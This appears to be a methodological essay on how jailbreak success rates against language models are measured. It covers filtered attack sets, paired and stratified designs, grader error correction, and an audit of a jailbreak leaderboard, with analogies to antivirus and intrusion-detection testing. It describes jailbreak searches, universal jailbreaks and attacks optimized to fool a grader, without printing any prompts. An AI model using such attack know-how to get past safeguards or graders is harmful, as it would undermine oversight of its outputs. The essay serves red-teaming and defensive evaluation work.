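But the antivirus filter discards less information than the jailbreak filter. An unprotected PC will run almost any program written for it, so the discarded files are mostly corrupt or made for another system. A language model without a guard still refuses many harmful requests, so many of the discarded jailbreaks are intact attacks that the model's own training stopped. Without them, nobody can calculate how often attacks succeed.

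Checking whether an attack succeeded is also easier for malware than for jailbreaks. In AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Methodology*, test computers visit malicious web addresses that would compromise an unprotected system. Monitoring software records changes to files, system settings, running programs and network traffic, so the laboratory doesn't have to rely on a product's own report that it blocked an attack.

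Vendors and testers still disagree about what counts as malware. AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* describes an older test with about 38,000 samples. Vendors disputed 38 of them, and the laboratory accepted 25 of the disputes. None of the disputed files was corrupt or clearly harmless, so the disagreement was about how risky software must be to count as malware.

Each vendor reviews only the samples its product missed, so this check can find labeling mistakes that lowered a product's score but not those that raised it. Even so, 25 samples in 38,000 is far smaller than the share of jailbreak "successes" that Wu and colleagues reclassified.

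### AMTSO's rules for products that protect AI agents

AMTSO has recently extended its approach to AI agents, which act for a user with tools such as email and web browsers. The June 2026 draft of its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) covers products that protect agents from attacks, but not the jailbreak resistance of the model alone. AMTSO adopted the guidelines in September, according to its *Documents*.

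Under the draft, a test case is normally valid only if the harmful outcome can occur with the product absent or switched off, which is the same rule as filtering for S0 = 1. Testers may keep an attack that can't cause harm as a harmless or control case, but may not count it as a missed detection. They record the model's own refusals separately and credit the product with a refusal only if the product demonstrably caused it.

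AMTSO recommends running each attack without the product both before and after the test, if possible, to catch changes such as a model update or a web server that has gone offline. The second run would also expose attacks that worked the first time by luck. Where randomness matters, AMTSO's draft calls for repeated runs and a report of how the outcomes varied.

Under AMTSO's older guidance on samples, testers also may not remove the samples that one component of a product detects in order to test another component, because the result wouldn't reflect real-world protection. If a company sells a jailbreak guard for use with other companies' models, the model isn't part of its product, and the company can reasonably leave out attacks that the model refuses. But if a company sells a chatbot with a built-in guard, the model's refusals are part of the product's protection. Testing only the attacks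 that get past the model would then break the rule, unless the company presents the result as a test of the guard alone.

### Intrusion detection and the DARPA data

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory created test data for intrusion detection systems with funding from DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense. The laboratory simulated the network of an Air Force base, used software to generate normal traffic, and staged attacks on the network. The 1999 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition, used about five million training records made from the 1998 data. Each record describes one network connection and is labeled as normal or as part of an attack.

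The organizers produced the hostile traffic themselves, so they didn't need a grader to identify it. But McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that the organizers had not shown that the normal traffic resembled real network traffic, so false-alarm rates measured on it might not apply elsewhere. McHugh also questioned whether the mix of attacks was realistic.

*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) found that the simulation had left traces that identified the attacks. Every internet packet carries a number that limits how far it can travel. In the 1999 data, the values 126 and 253 appeared only in hostile traffic, while most normal traffic had 127 or 254. A detector could recognize many attacks from this number without learning anything about attacks in general. Five fixed phrases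 similarly revealed the planted instructions in AgentDojo.

About 80% of the KDD training records are attacks, whereas Axelsson's example of a realistic network had 20 intrusion records in a million. *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, 2009) also found that 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates. Some attacks flood a network with identical connections, so a detector's score depended heavily on how it handled a few kinds of flood.

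### NSL-KDD and selection by difficulty

Tavallaee and colleagues removed the duplicates, but most of the remaining records were very easy to classify. To address this, they trained seven kinds of classifier on each of three samples of the data and grouped the records by how many of the 21 resulting classifiers labeled them correctly. Their new dataset, NSL-KDD, keeps a smaller share of the larger groups. The easiest group had 83% of the distinct test records, so they kept only 17% of that group (100% minus 83%).

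| Classifiers that were right (of 21) | Distinct test records | Records kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 589 | 585 | 99% |
| 6–10 | 847 | 838 | 99% |
| 11–15 | 3,540 | 3,378 | 95% |
| 16–20 | 7,845 | 7,049 | 90% |
| 21 | 64,468 | 10,694 | 17% |

This makes classifiers look much less accurate. J48, a decision tree, was 93.8% accurate on the original test records, 81.1% on NSL-KDD, and 64.0% on a harder version without the easiest group of records.

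The counts in the table show that nearly all of J48's 13-point drop comes from selecting harder records, and that removing duplicates made little difference. J48's two NSL-KDD results imply that it classified practically every record in the easiest group correctly. If that group had kept its original share of the distinct records, J48 would be about 94% accurate on them, almost the same as on the original data.

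The support vector machine, another of the seven kinds of classifier, shows the opposite effect. Its accuracy rose from 65.0% on the original records to 69.5% on NSL-KDD. The same calculation gives about 90% on the distinct records, so the duplicates must have included many that it got wrong. Removing the duplicates raised its accuracy by about 25 points, and selecting harder records reversed most of that gain.

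NSL-KDD makes differences between good classifiers easier to see, but an accuracy of 81% on it doesn't mean the classifier mislabels 19% of the traffic on any network. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the seven kinds of classifier used to determine which records were hard, because a new kind that makes different mistakes has an advantage, as did the language models that weren't used as the reference in Phang and colleagues' tests. Unlike an archive of successful jailbreaks, NSL-KDD keeps some of the easy cases, and readers can use the published counts to work out how much the selection matters.

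### Successful and failed attacks on image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input, often an image, with small changes that cause a model to misclassify it. The changes may be too slight for a person to notice. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) tested a detector that simplifies each image by reducing its range of colors or blurring it. The detector flags the image if the model's predictions for the original and simplified versions differ too much.

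Xu, Evans and Qi applied nine to eleven attacks to 100 images from each of three datasets. They used half of the resulting images, along with normal ones, to set up the detector and the other half to test it. They reported the results for successful and failed attacks separately:

| Dataset | Successful attacks detected | Failed attacks detected | Normal images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.2% | 20.0% | 4.0% |
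| CIFAR-10 (small color images) | 84.5% | 22.2% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 85.9% | 25.0% | 8.3% |

They separated failed attacks from normal images because detecting a failed attack can give early warning of an attacker, while an alarm on a normal image is always unwanted. They left failed attacks out of their overall measure of how well the detector tells attacks from normal images because they weren't sure whether it should flag a failed attack.

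The gap between the first two columns is large because the detector checks for predictions that change when the image is simplified. A failed attack leaves the original prediction correct, so simplifying the image often changes the prediction little.

The filter matters more when more attacks fail. About 13% failed on MNIST, but only 2% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The distance formula given earlier gives a detection rate of about 88% for all attacks on MNIST, ten points lower than for successful ones. The difference is less than two points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The detection rates for failed attacks on those two datasets are very uncertain, because each comes from about a dozen images.

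Xu, Evans and Qi also compared their detector, feature squeezing, with MagNet at equal false-positive rates. On MNIST, MagNet led by 23 points on all attacks and by 17 points on successful ones. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing led by about 11 points on both sets of attacks. Counting only successful attacks didn't change which detector was better on either dataset.

These attacks were designed without accounting for the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) consider this the weakest kind of test, which any defense should easily pass.

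Later work still filters out failed attacks but sometimes calculates the detection rate over original images instead of altered ones. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) applies many attacks to each image, discards the altered images that don't fool the classifier, and counts the original image as detected only if the detector catches every remaining version. This test is stricter than averaging over attacks and fits a setting where the attacker can choose the best one.

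However, the score now also depends on how many attacks succeed against the classifier. Suppose a detector catches each successful attack with 90% probability, independently of the others. An image with two successful attacks then has an 81% chance of counting as detected, while an image with ten has a 35% chance. The same detector would therefore score lower when protecting a weaker classifier.

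### Attacking only what the model first gets right

Xu, Evans and Qi attacked 100 images from each dataset, all of which the model had labeled correctly. This convention is common because an attacker has nothing to do if the model is already wrong. But it affects what a success rate means, especially for an inaccurate model.

Suppose two models classify the same 1,000 images, and an attack makes half of each model's correct answers wrong and leaves its wrong answers wrong.

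| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 990 | 680 |
| Made wrong by the attack | 495 | 340 |
| Success rate on images first labeled correctly | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks as a share of all images | 49.5% | 34% |
| Wrong answers after the attack, as a share of all images | 50.5% | 66% |

The 50% measures what the attack adds, and the last row measures how often each model is wrong under attack. Dividing the successful attacks by all the images makes model B look more robust, but only because it classified fewer images correctly before the attack. The convention avoids that mistake, but the comparison still isn't entirely fair because the attacker tries 990 images on model A and only 680 on model B. The 680 are probably easier for a model to classify than the average image, and may also be harder to attack. Testing both models on images that both label correctly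 would remove this difference.

For jailbreaks, the equivalent is to start only with harmful requests that the model refuses in their plain form. Like the image convention, this selects on what happens before the attack, so failed attacks stay in the denominator and the tester can still calculate a success rate. A set filtered to successful attacks selects on the result of the attack itself, so it leaves out the failures.

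Selecting on the first answer can still overcount successful attacks if the model's answers vary. A model may refuse a plain request once and answer it the next time, and if the second request included an attack, the answer would be counted as a success for the attack. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controls for this. It tests attacks on Jev, a model that answers with a probability, a choice or a rating instead of text. The researchers sent each of 862 questions twice without an attack and counted attacks only on questions that Jev had answered correctly both times. They also sent unchanged questions again to measure how often the answers changed without an attack.

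The attacks made 46.3% of Jev's correct answers wrong, compared with 0.17% when the questions were unchanged, so random variation explains almost none of the effect. The 0.17% may be unusually low, because the reference answers for 586 of the questions were Jev's stable answers over ten runs. Nguyen and colleagues' repeated runs suggest that the unchanged-question control could matter much more for plain harmful requests to a chatbot.

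Hu and colleagues also had to check that an attack hadn't changed the correct answer. Language models reviewed most of the altered questions, and the team kept 5,586 of 7,802 overall. Only variants that had fooled at least one model got a second, stricter review, which removes more false successes. Any invalid variants left among the failures still count in the denominator, which makes the success rate slightly too low.

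### Sampling problems in machine learning for security

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from leading security conferences over ten years for ten common mistakes. Every paper had at least three. The most common was sampling bias, which was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. Sampling bias means that the data don't adequately represent the situation in which the system would be used.

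The next most common problem, at 73%, was data snooping, which means using information in training that wouldn't be available in practice. More than half of the papers also had some problem with their performance measure, relied only on laboratory tests, or made unsuitable assumptions about the attacker.

Arp and colleagues demonstrated sampling bias with Android apps. In a large public collection, most of the harmless apps come from Google's app store, while many of the malicious ones come from Chinese stores. A detector can therefore do well by learning which store an app came from. The address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs that an app was harmless. When they took both kinds of app from Google's store, the share of malware caught fell by more than 10% for one detector and more than 15% for another. Accuracy hardly changed, because most of the apps were harmless.

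A jailbreak detector takes the same shortcut when it learns to tell red teamers from ordinary users. Filtering out failed attacks doesn't prevent this, because the red teamers' successful attacks have the same style as their failed ones.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) measured how much the timing of samples affects test results, using about 129,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, around 10% of them malicious. Researchers conventionally split such a collection at random, so a detector may train on malware from 2016 and be tested on older relatives of it. Pendlebury and colleagues instead trained detectors on the older apps and tested them month by month on apps from the next two years.

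They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and the share of malware detected and ranges from 0 to 1. The score of a detector called Drebin fell from 0.91 with a random split to an average of 0.58 over the two years. The score of another detector, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

They also required a realistic proportion of malware in the test, because the F1 score depends on that proportion. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. The same detector has an F1 score of 0.92 if half the apps are malicious and 0.77 if a tenth are.

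A filtered set of old jailbreaks raises the same concern about timing. If a developer trains a guard in 2026 on all publicly available data and tests it on jailbreaks from 2024, the training data may include those prompts or close copies. Removing exact copies doesn't solve this because close variants can remain, just as a random split of Android apps can put different files from the same malware family in both the training and test sets. The test would have to use attacks that appeared after the developer collected the training data.

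TESSERACT's labels are also a compromise. It treated an app as malicious if at least four antivirus scanners flagged it and as harmless if none did, and left out the apps in between. AMTSO would not accept scanner results alone as validation, but running more than 100,000 apps and checking what each one does would be a huge task. Leaving out the doubtful apps probably makes the test easier.

### Where the comparison with jailbreaks breaks down

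The success filter works best in antivirus testing because malware behaves fairly consistently. If a file infects an unprotected computer once, it will usually do so again, so there is little regression to the mean. Exceptions include malware that hides from monitoring tools and web addresses that deliver an attack only once. By contrast, a jailbreak that succeeds once often fails when repeated, as the reruns in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* showed.

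A laboratory can also take its 10,000 samples from malware that is already spreading. Criminals send the same file to many people, so how often computers encounter a file is a reasonable measure of its importance. Some jailbreak prompts also spread this way, but an attacker can easily have a language model rewrite a prompt for each new request. No published data show how often people use particular jailbreaks against commercial chatbots, so testers can't yet select them by prevalence as antivirus laboratories do with malware.

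Antivirus test results do not support broad claims about safety. In the *Real-World Protection Test Methodology*, AV-Comparatives warns that a score of 100% shows only that a product protected against the samples in the test. It adds that nearly all the major products handle the exploits in its tests well, which may be one reason the scores look high. A test of common samples would be unlikely to include malware written for a targeted attack on one company.

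## Designs that keep or reweight the discarded attempts

Jailbreak testers who discard failed attempts can't measure the success rate without the defense, the new successes that the defense creates, or the jailbreaks that the grader missed. They can measure all three if they keep every attempt or, where that isn't practical, keep a random sample of the failures and weight it to represent all of them. Antivirus laboratories have less need to do this because they lose little by discarding samples that don't work.

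### The paired design

The most direct method is to run the same attempts with and without the defense and discard nothing.

The tester first fixes the harmful requests, the attacks and the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of a quantity that depends on what counts as success, which population the requests represent and what the attacker is allowed to do. A tester who settles these points after seeing some results can easily end up making choices that make the defense look better. Using a whole public collection, or a subset that its designers defined, also helps later researchers. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations with as few as 40 requests and point out that such subsets only shift work to the next team, which has to rerun every baseline on them.

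Each search should use its full budget, even if it succeeds early. If it stops when the grader reports a jailbreak, the grader's mistakes affect which responses are generated.

The tester then runs every attempt several times without the defense and the same number of times with it, using the same settings and alternating between the two. An adaptive attack's prompts depend on the defense, so they can't be fixed in advance. For these attacks, the tester fixes the search method and its budget, runs separate searches with and without the defense, and compares how many requests each search finds a successful jailbreak for.

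The tester stores every response, including refusals and blocked prompts, along with the settings and the date. The tester can then replace a bad grader later without querying the model again. Nguyen and colleagues also note that a comparison between graders is fair only if they score the same saved responses.

The final grader should be one that neither guided the attack nor serves as the defense. An attack optimized against a grader may end up fooling the grader instead of the target model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* included one such attack, GCG-REINFORCE, which adds a grader's feedback to the older GCG attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, the grader JailJudge separated harmful from harmless answers worst for GCG-REINFORCE and best for plain GCG. This is consistent with the concern, but it is only one comparison, on answers that another grader had already filtered.

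### Reading the full table

Suppose a tester applies five attacks to each of 200 requests and runs each of the 1,000 resulting attempts ten times with the defense and ten times without it. Pairing each run with the defense to a run of the same attempt without it gives 10,000 pairs of outcomes. Assume for now that the grader makes no mistakes.

| | Succeeds with the defense (S1 = 1) | Fails with the defense (S1 = 0) | Total |
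|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without it (S0 = 1) | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Fails without it (S0 = 0) | 150 | 8,850 | 9,000 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The defense lowers the ASR from 10% to 4%, a 60% reduction. A tester who kept only the top row would have reported a 75% reduction.

Some of the 150 new successes are luck, because the tester pairs defended and undefended runs of each attempt arbitrarily. To estimate how many, the tester can pair undefended runs of the same attempt with each other. If about 140 in 10,000 of those pairs also go from failure to success, the defense probably caused few of the 150. The pairing doesn't affect the totals, so successes still drop from 1,000 to 400.

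The 10,000 pairs are not 10,000 independent pieces of evidence, because some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. Each request contributes 50 outcomes without the defense. If two outcomes for the same request have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is:

10,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) ≈ 640

The 95% interval for the undefended ASR is then about 7.7% to 12.3%, instead of the 9.4% to 10.6% that a naive calculation gives. More runs of each attempt would barely narrow it, because even unlimited runs would raise the effective sample size to only about 670. A tester who wants a narrower interval needs more requests.

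A clustered bootstrap is a simple way to get the interval. The tester draws 200 requests at random from the 200, allowing repeats, keeps all the runs of each drawn request in both conditions, and recalculates the result. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The same procedure works for both the reduction in ASR and the share of past successes that the defense stops.

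### Success within several tries

The stored runs can also show how often an attacker with several tries would succeed. If k of a prompt's M stored runs succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success in N tries is:

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N runs from M, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With 2 successes in 20 runs, the estimated chance of at least one success in five tries is 44.7%. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), Chen and colleagues introduced the formula to evaluate models that write code. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses it for jailbreaks too, averaging the results over prompts.

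Estimating p as k/M and calculating 1 − (1 − k/M)^N gives 41.0% here, but this method's estimates are too low on average. Sometimes k/M is above the true p and sometimes below, and an overestimate raises the calculated chance by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. The formula with all the draws avoids this bias because any N of the stored runs are a fair sample of what an attacker with N tries would get.

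This works only if the runs are independent and the tester chose M in advance. A tester who always stops at the first success has not chosen M in advance, and for a prompt with p = 0.1, the ratio of successes to runs would then average 26%. *Beyond Pass@k* adds that M should be fairly large compared with N, or the estimate will be unstable.

The formula uses only the stored runs. If none of a prompt's 20 runs succeeded, it returns zero for any N up to 20, but a prompt with p = 0.01 fails 20 times in a row 82% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attacker with 90 tries would succeed with such a prompt about 60% of the time.

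For larger budgets, Feng and colleagues extrapolate from the Beta distribution that they fit to the requests' success probabilities. If a share A of requests breaks within n tries, their estimate for N tries is:

1 − (1 − A) × (n / N)^a

Here a is the parameter of the Beta distribution that describes how many requests have a very low chance of success. If 60% of requests break within 100 tries and a is 0.4, the estimate for 1,000 tries is 84%. Using 100 tries per request, the team predicted the success rate within 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points (the paper gives 1.25 elsewhere), compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The fit applies only to the attack, model, grader and mix of requests that produced it.

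### Grouping attempts by how often they succeed

If few attempts succeed, most runs in the full paired design end in refusals. A stratified design tests fewer of the refused attempts but still includes some. The tester first runs every attempt a few times without the defense and uses those runs only to sort the attempts into groups that never, sometimes or usually succeed. The tester then draws a random sample from each group and runs the sampled attempts again, with and without the defense.

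The fresh runs matter because of regression to the mean. The "never" group has a success rate of zero on the runs used to form it, but its true rate is probably higher. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) shows a similar gap on reasoning problems, not jailbreaks. A model that had solved none of the selected problems in earlier runs solved about 19.5% of them when given 128 fresh tries at each.

To combine the groups, the tester gives each sampled attempt a sampling weight, the inverse of its chance of being sampled. In the following example, the tester uses five runs to sort 10,000 attempts into groups, then runs the sampled attempts again to measure their success rates.

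| Group | Attempts | Sampled | Weight | ASR without the defense | ASR with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never succeeded | 9,000 | 300 | 30 | 1% | 1% |
| Sometimes | 800 | 200 | 4 | 30% | 15% |
| Usually | 200 | 200 | 1 | 90% | 18% |

After weighting, these rates imply about 510 successes per 10,000 runs without the defense and 246 with it, a 52% reduction in ASR. Pooling the 700 sampled attempts without weights would give a 72% reduction, because attempts that usually succeed make up 2% of the population but 29% of the sample.

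The "never" group accounts for 18% of the successes without the defense and 37% of those with it. A filtered set would miss most of these successes. Each group's results are also worth reporting separately, because this defense works well on reliable attacks but does not reduce the rare successes.

The best way to divide the sample depends on what the tester wants to measure. With one run per sampled attempt, the most precise estimate of the overall undefended ASR comes from sampling each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. Here that would put about two-thirds of the sample in the "never" group and 5% in the "usually" group. Sampling the groups more evenly, as in the table, gives more information about how the defense handles reliable attacks.

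*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) gives some idea of how large the groups might be. Larsen sent 876 plain harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each at a range of temperatures, and a grader labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of the requests got the same label every time, usually refusal. Attacks will probably produce a different mix, since these requests were unmodified.

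Larsen recommends one run per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single run at temperature 1 agreed with the result of repeated runs 90.3% of the time. But these numbers apply to finding a prompt's usual label. A prompt that succeeds 5% of the time will be refused in all three runs 86% of the time, so three runs are enough to form rough groups but not to declare a prompt harmless.

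The groups may also differ in subject. In Larsen's data, 89% of the copyright requests had unstable labels, compared with 22% of the hacking requests. A "sometimes" group could therefore consist largely of requests for song lyrics, which few people would consider the main danger. Sampling separately by type of harm within each group avoids this.

### Weighting human labels

The same method solves partial verification bias, because people can label a sample of the responses that the grader didn't flag. But the tester has to weight the labels.

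Suppose a grader flags 400 of 10,000 responses as successful jailbreaks. People label 200 of the flagged responses and find 180 real successes. They also label 200 of the 9,600 unflagged responses and find 10.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 400 | 9,600 |
| Labeled | 200 | 200 |
| Real successes among the labeled | 180 | 10 |
| Weight | 2 | 48 |
| Estimated real successes overall | 360 | 480 |

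The grader missed 10 of 190 real successes, or 5%, when the labels are counted without weights. With weights, it missed 480 of 840, or 57%. The true success rate is 8.4%, compared with the grader's 4%.

The unweighted miss rate is low only because the tester chose to label as many flagged responses as unflagged ones. If the tester had labeled 2,000 unflagged responses and found 100 real successes, the unweighted miss rate would have been 36% with the same grader.

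The weighted result is uncertain because it depends on just ten responses. The 95% interval for 10 successes in 200 is about 2.7% to 9.0%, which means 260 to 860 missed successes. The miss rate could therefore be from 42% to 70%, and the true success rate from 6% to 12%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the flagged group. Even if none of the 200 had been successes, up to about 144 missed successes would still have been plausible.

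Labeling mistakes also affect the estimate more in the unflagged group. One refusal wrongly labeled as a jailbreak adds 48 successes to the estimate. It makes sense to have a second person check every positive label in this group and a random sample of the negative ones.

### The AI Security Leaderboard audit

Timm and colleagues labeled responses that their grader had not flagged, which few teams do. Their grader uses a language model to score how far an answer complies, how relevant it is to the request, and how many of the listed harmful details it contains. An answer counts as a success only if all three scores reach a threshold.

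They validated it on 600 responses. They drew 400 from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had often failed in early tests, balancing flagged and unflagged responses and spreading the sample across the types of harm. They drew the other 200 at random from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which had rarely failed.

The team didn't reweight its published false positive rate of 2.3% and miss rate of 23.6%. They are raw shares of the pooled sample, 8 of 354 failures and 58 of 246 successes. All 246 successes came from Grok and Gemini, and the counts for those two models show what the grader's verdicts were worth:

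| Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Labeled | Real successes |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 194 | 188 (97%) |
| Unflagged | 206 | 58 (28%) |

The grader's flags were almost always right, but more than a quarter of the responses it didn't flag were jailbreaks too. Its miss rate in ordinary use therefore depends on the share of responses it flags. In the sample, it flagged nearly half. If it had flagged 20% of the responses in the early tests, the weighted miss rate would be 54%, and at 10% it would be 72%. The audit's tables don't include the actual share, which an exact correction would need for each combination of model, dataset and type of harm. Since Timm and colleagues describe the early attacks on these two models as substantially successful, the share may have been fairly high and the bias smaller than in these examples.

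The leaderboard's results also suggest that the grader's miss rate can't be this high for every jailbreak. If the grader missed half of the successes from every jailbreak, hardly any could reach the 75% needed to count as universal, but a random search found 18 universal jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Either the weighted miss rate is much lower than 54%, or the grader misses few successes from these jailbreaks and many from others.

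The labelers confirmed no successes among the 200 responses from the two robust models, Claude and GPT. This is good evidence that successes were rare, but it leaves the grader's miss rate on those models unknown. Timm and colleagues argue that the error rates don't affect the comparison between models. The evidence for this is reasonable for Grok and Gemini, where the grader's miss rates were similar (23.0% and 24.7%), but there is none for Claude and GPT. Grading errors probably don't change the ranking anyway, because the team found dozens of universal jailbreaks on the weaker models and none on the stronger ones.

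The audit also filtered which responses it rechecked. After the first round of labeling, people reviewed the 84 responses on which the grader and the labelers disagreed, without seeing either verdict. They changed 18 of the human labels, all to match the grader, and agreement rose from 86.0% to 89.0%. This review could hardly have lowered agreement, because nobody rechecked the 516 responses on which the grader and the first labeler agreed, and some of those may be mistakes that both made. Also rechecking a random sample of the agreements would have given a fairer figure.

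### Correcting the success rate for grader errors

If a tester knows the grader's error rates, a formula can recover the true success rate without labels for every response. It comes from solving the earlier equation for the observed rate, and statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true success rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this formula for language-model graders in general. In the labeling example, the weighted TPR is 42.9% and the weighted FPR is 0.44%. For an observed rate of 4%, the formula gives a corrected rate of 8.4%, the same as the weighted count.

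With the unweighted error rates of 94.7% and 9.5%, the formula gives an impossible success rate of −6.5%. Having too few labels can also produce negative results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommended products exist, applied the correction to a film dataset where one of the error rates came from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

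Small errors in the estimated FPR matter most when successes are rare. With a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 2% and a true success rate of 1%, the grader marks 2.9% of attempts as successes. If the tester estimates the FPR at 1%, the corrected success rate is 2.1%, about twice the true rate. An estimate of 3% makes the corrected rate slightly negative.

The interval therefore has to include the uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, does this with 10,000 bootstrap rounds. Each round resamples whole papers, draws new values for the grader's two error rates based on how many labels they were estimated from, and applies the formula. A jailbreak tester could use the same method, resampling requests instead of papers.

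The formula adds no information to the weighted count for the responses that supplied the labels. But a tester can measure the grader's error rates once and reuse them for other attacks, models or defenses. This reuse is valid only if the grader's chance of being right depends only on whether the response is really a success.

Suppose a defense halves the true ASR, from 20% to 10%, but makes the model produce garbled text that the grader often mistakes for compliance:

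| | Without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
| True ASR | 20% | 10% |
| Grader's TPR | 90% | 90% |
| Grader's FPR | 2% | 12% |
| Observed ASR | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| Corrected with the undefended error rates | 20% | 20.2% |
| Corrected with separate error rates | 20% | 10% |

If the correction uses error rates measured on the undefended model, it makes an effective defense look useless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* mentions a defense that might cause this problem, Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to answer unsafe requests with meaningless text. The study didn't test graders on defended models.

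*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly shared error rates can fail on real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology exam questions, and a language model graded them. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
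| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction gave a worse result than no correction, and the result pointed in the wrong direction with high confidence. Using separate error rates avoided the false confidence, but it took twice as many labels and the interval was still too wide to be useful. The grader was very poor at judging Gemma, with a TPR only 9 points above its FPR. The formula divides by this difference, so it magnifies any mistake about elevenfold.

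Fiedler recommends reporting TPR minus FPR for each model, with an interval, and weakening the claim if this value is small or varies between models. Jailbreak testers would do this for each attack, in both the defended and undefended runs. This doesn't guarantee a correct comparison. On mathematics questions, the value could have been the same for both models, but the shared correction still showed a clear lead for Qwen when the two models were practically equal.

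### Prediction-powered inference

The last row of the table uses a version of prediction-powered inference. This method combines the grader's verdicts on all responses with human labels for a random sample of them:

true success rate = grader's rate on all responses + (human rate − grader's rate) on the labeled sample

Suppose the grader flags 4.0% of 10,000 responses. In a random sample of 500, people find that 9.6% are real successes, and the grader flags 5.0%. The estimated success rate is 4.0 + (9.6 − 5.0) = 8.6%. This is lower than the 9.6% people found because the sample has a larger share of flagged responses than the full set, and so probably a larger share of real successes.

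PPI++ adds a factor λ that controls how much the grader counts:

true success rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all responses − grader's rate on the sample)

The tester chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. That would be about 0.85 for the grader in this example and zero for a grader no better than chance. When λ is zero, the estimate is the average of the human labels. A bad grader therefore wastes effort but doesn't distort the result much, whereas it can severely distort the result of the Rogan–Gladen formula.

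The method assumes that the labeled sample represents the responses in question, but not that the grader has the same error rates everywhere. A tester who compares two defenses needs labels for both. Labeling only the responses to one attack and applying the result to another assumes again that the grader's error rates are the same for both. Fiedler shows that PPI++ with shared labels becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator once λ is set to remove the bias.

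A random sample is also inefficient when successes are rare. If 0.1% of responses are real successes, 500 random labels will probably contain none. In that case, it is better to oversample flagged responses and weight the labels, as in the earlier example. Even so, PPI++ estimated Gemma's lead in the biology comparison at three times its true size, with an interval that excluded the true value, though it got the direction right.

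### What these designs cost

The best argument against keeping every attempt is the number of runs it requires on strong models. If one attempt in 1,000 works, a tester needs about 100,000 undefended runs to observe 100 successes, and the paired design doubles that. A filtered set from a weaker model supplies 100 successes with very few runs, but those attacks may differ from the ones that work on the strong model.

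Finding attacks often takes more compute than rerunning them. According to Beyer and colleagues, the GCG attack with its default settings takes 256,000 forward passes through the model for each request, plus the backward passes, while rerunning the finished prompt takes only one response. A tester who has already searched for attacks has the failed ones too, so testing the defense on a random sample of them adds little compute.

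Testers can also save money by screening attacks in stages. Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 jailbreaks on each model with 40 requests, eight for each of five types of harm. Only jailbreaks that succeeded on at least four of the eight went on to more requests. The screen takes 60,000 responses per model, while running every jailbreak on all 360 requests would take 540,000. If the grader is accurate, a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing, while one that works on 20% has a 6% chance. The later stages include only jailbreaks that passed, so they are suitable for finding universal jailbreaks. An average ASR can still be calculated from the first stage, which includes every jailbreak.

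Human labels are a further expense. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labeled 2,370 responses in-house and used a commercial service for another 4,272. It also avoided commercial target models, partly because submitting harmful requests often got the researchers' accounts suspended. Suspensions can bias results as well as delay them, because the missing runs are probably not a random sample.

Publishing the attempts can be dangerous, even the failed ones, because an attack that fails on one model may work on another. Timm and colleagues removed operational details from their report and offer the full version only to governments, developers, safety institutes and established researchers. But a tester can still publish the counts, weights and outcome of each attempt under a code number, without the prompts or responses. Readers could then check the calculations, but not the grading.

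### When to use a filtered set

None of this makes filtered sets useless. They are the right tool when the question is about particular attacks that are known to work.

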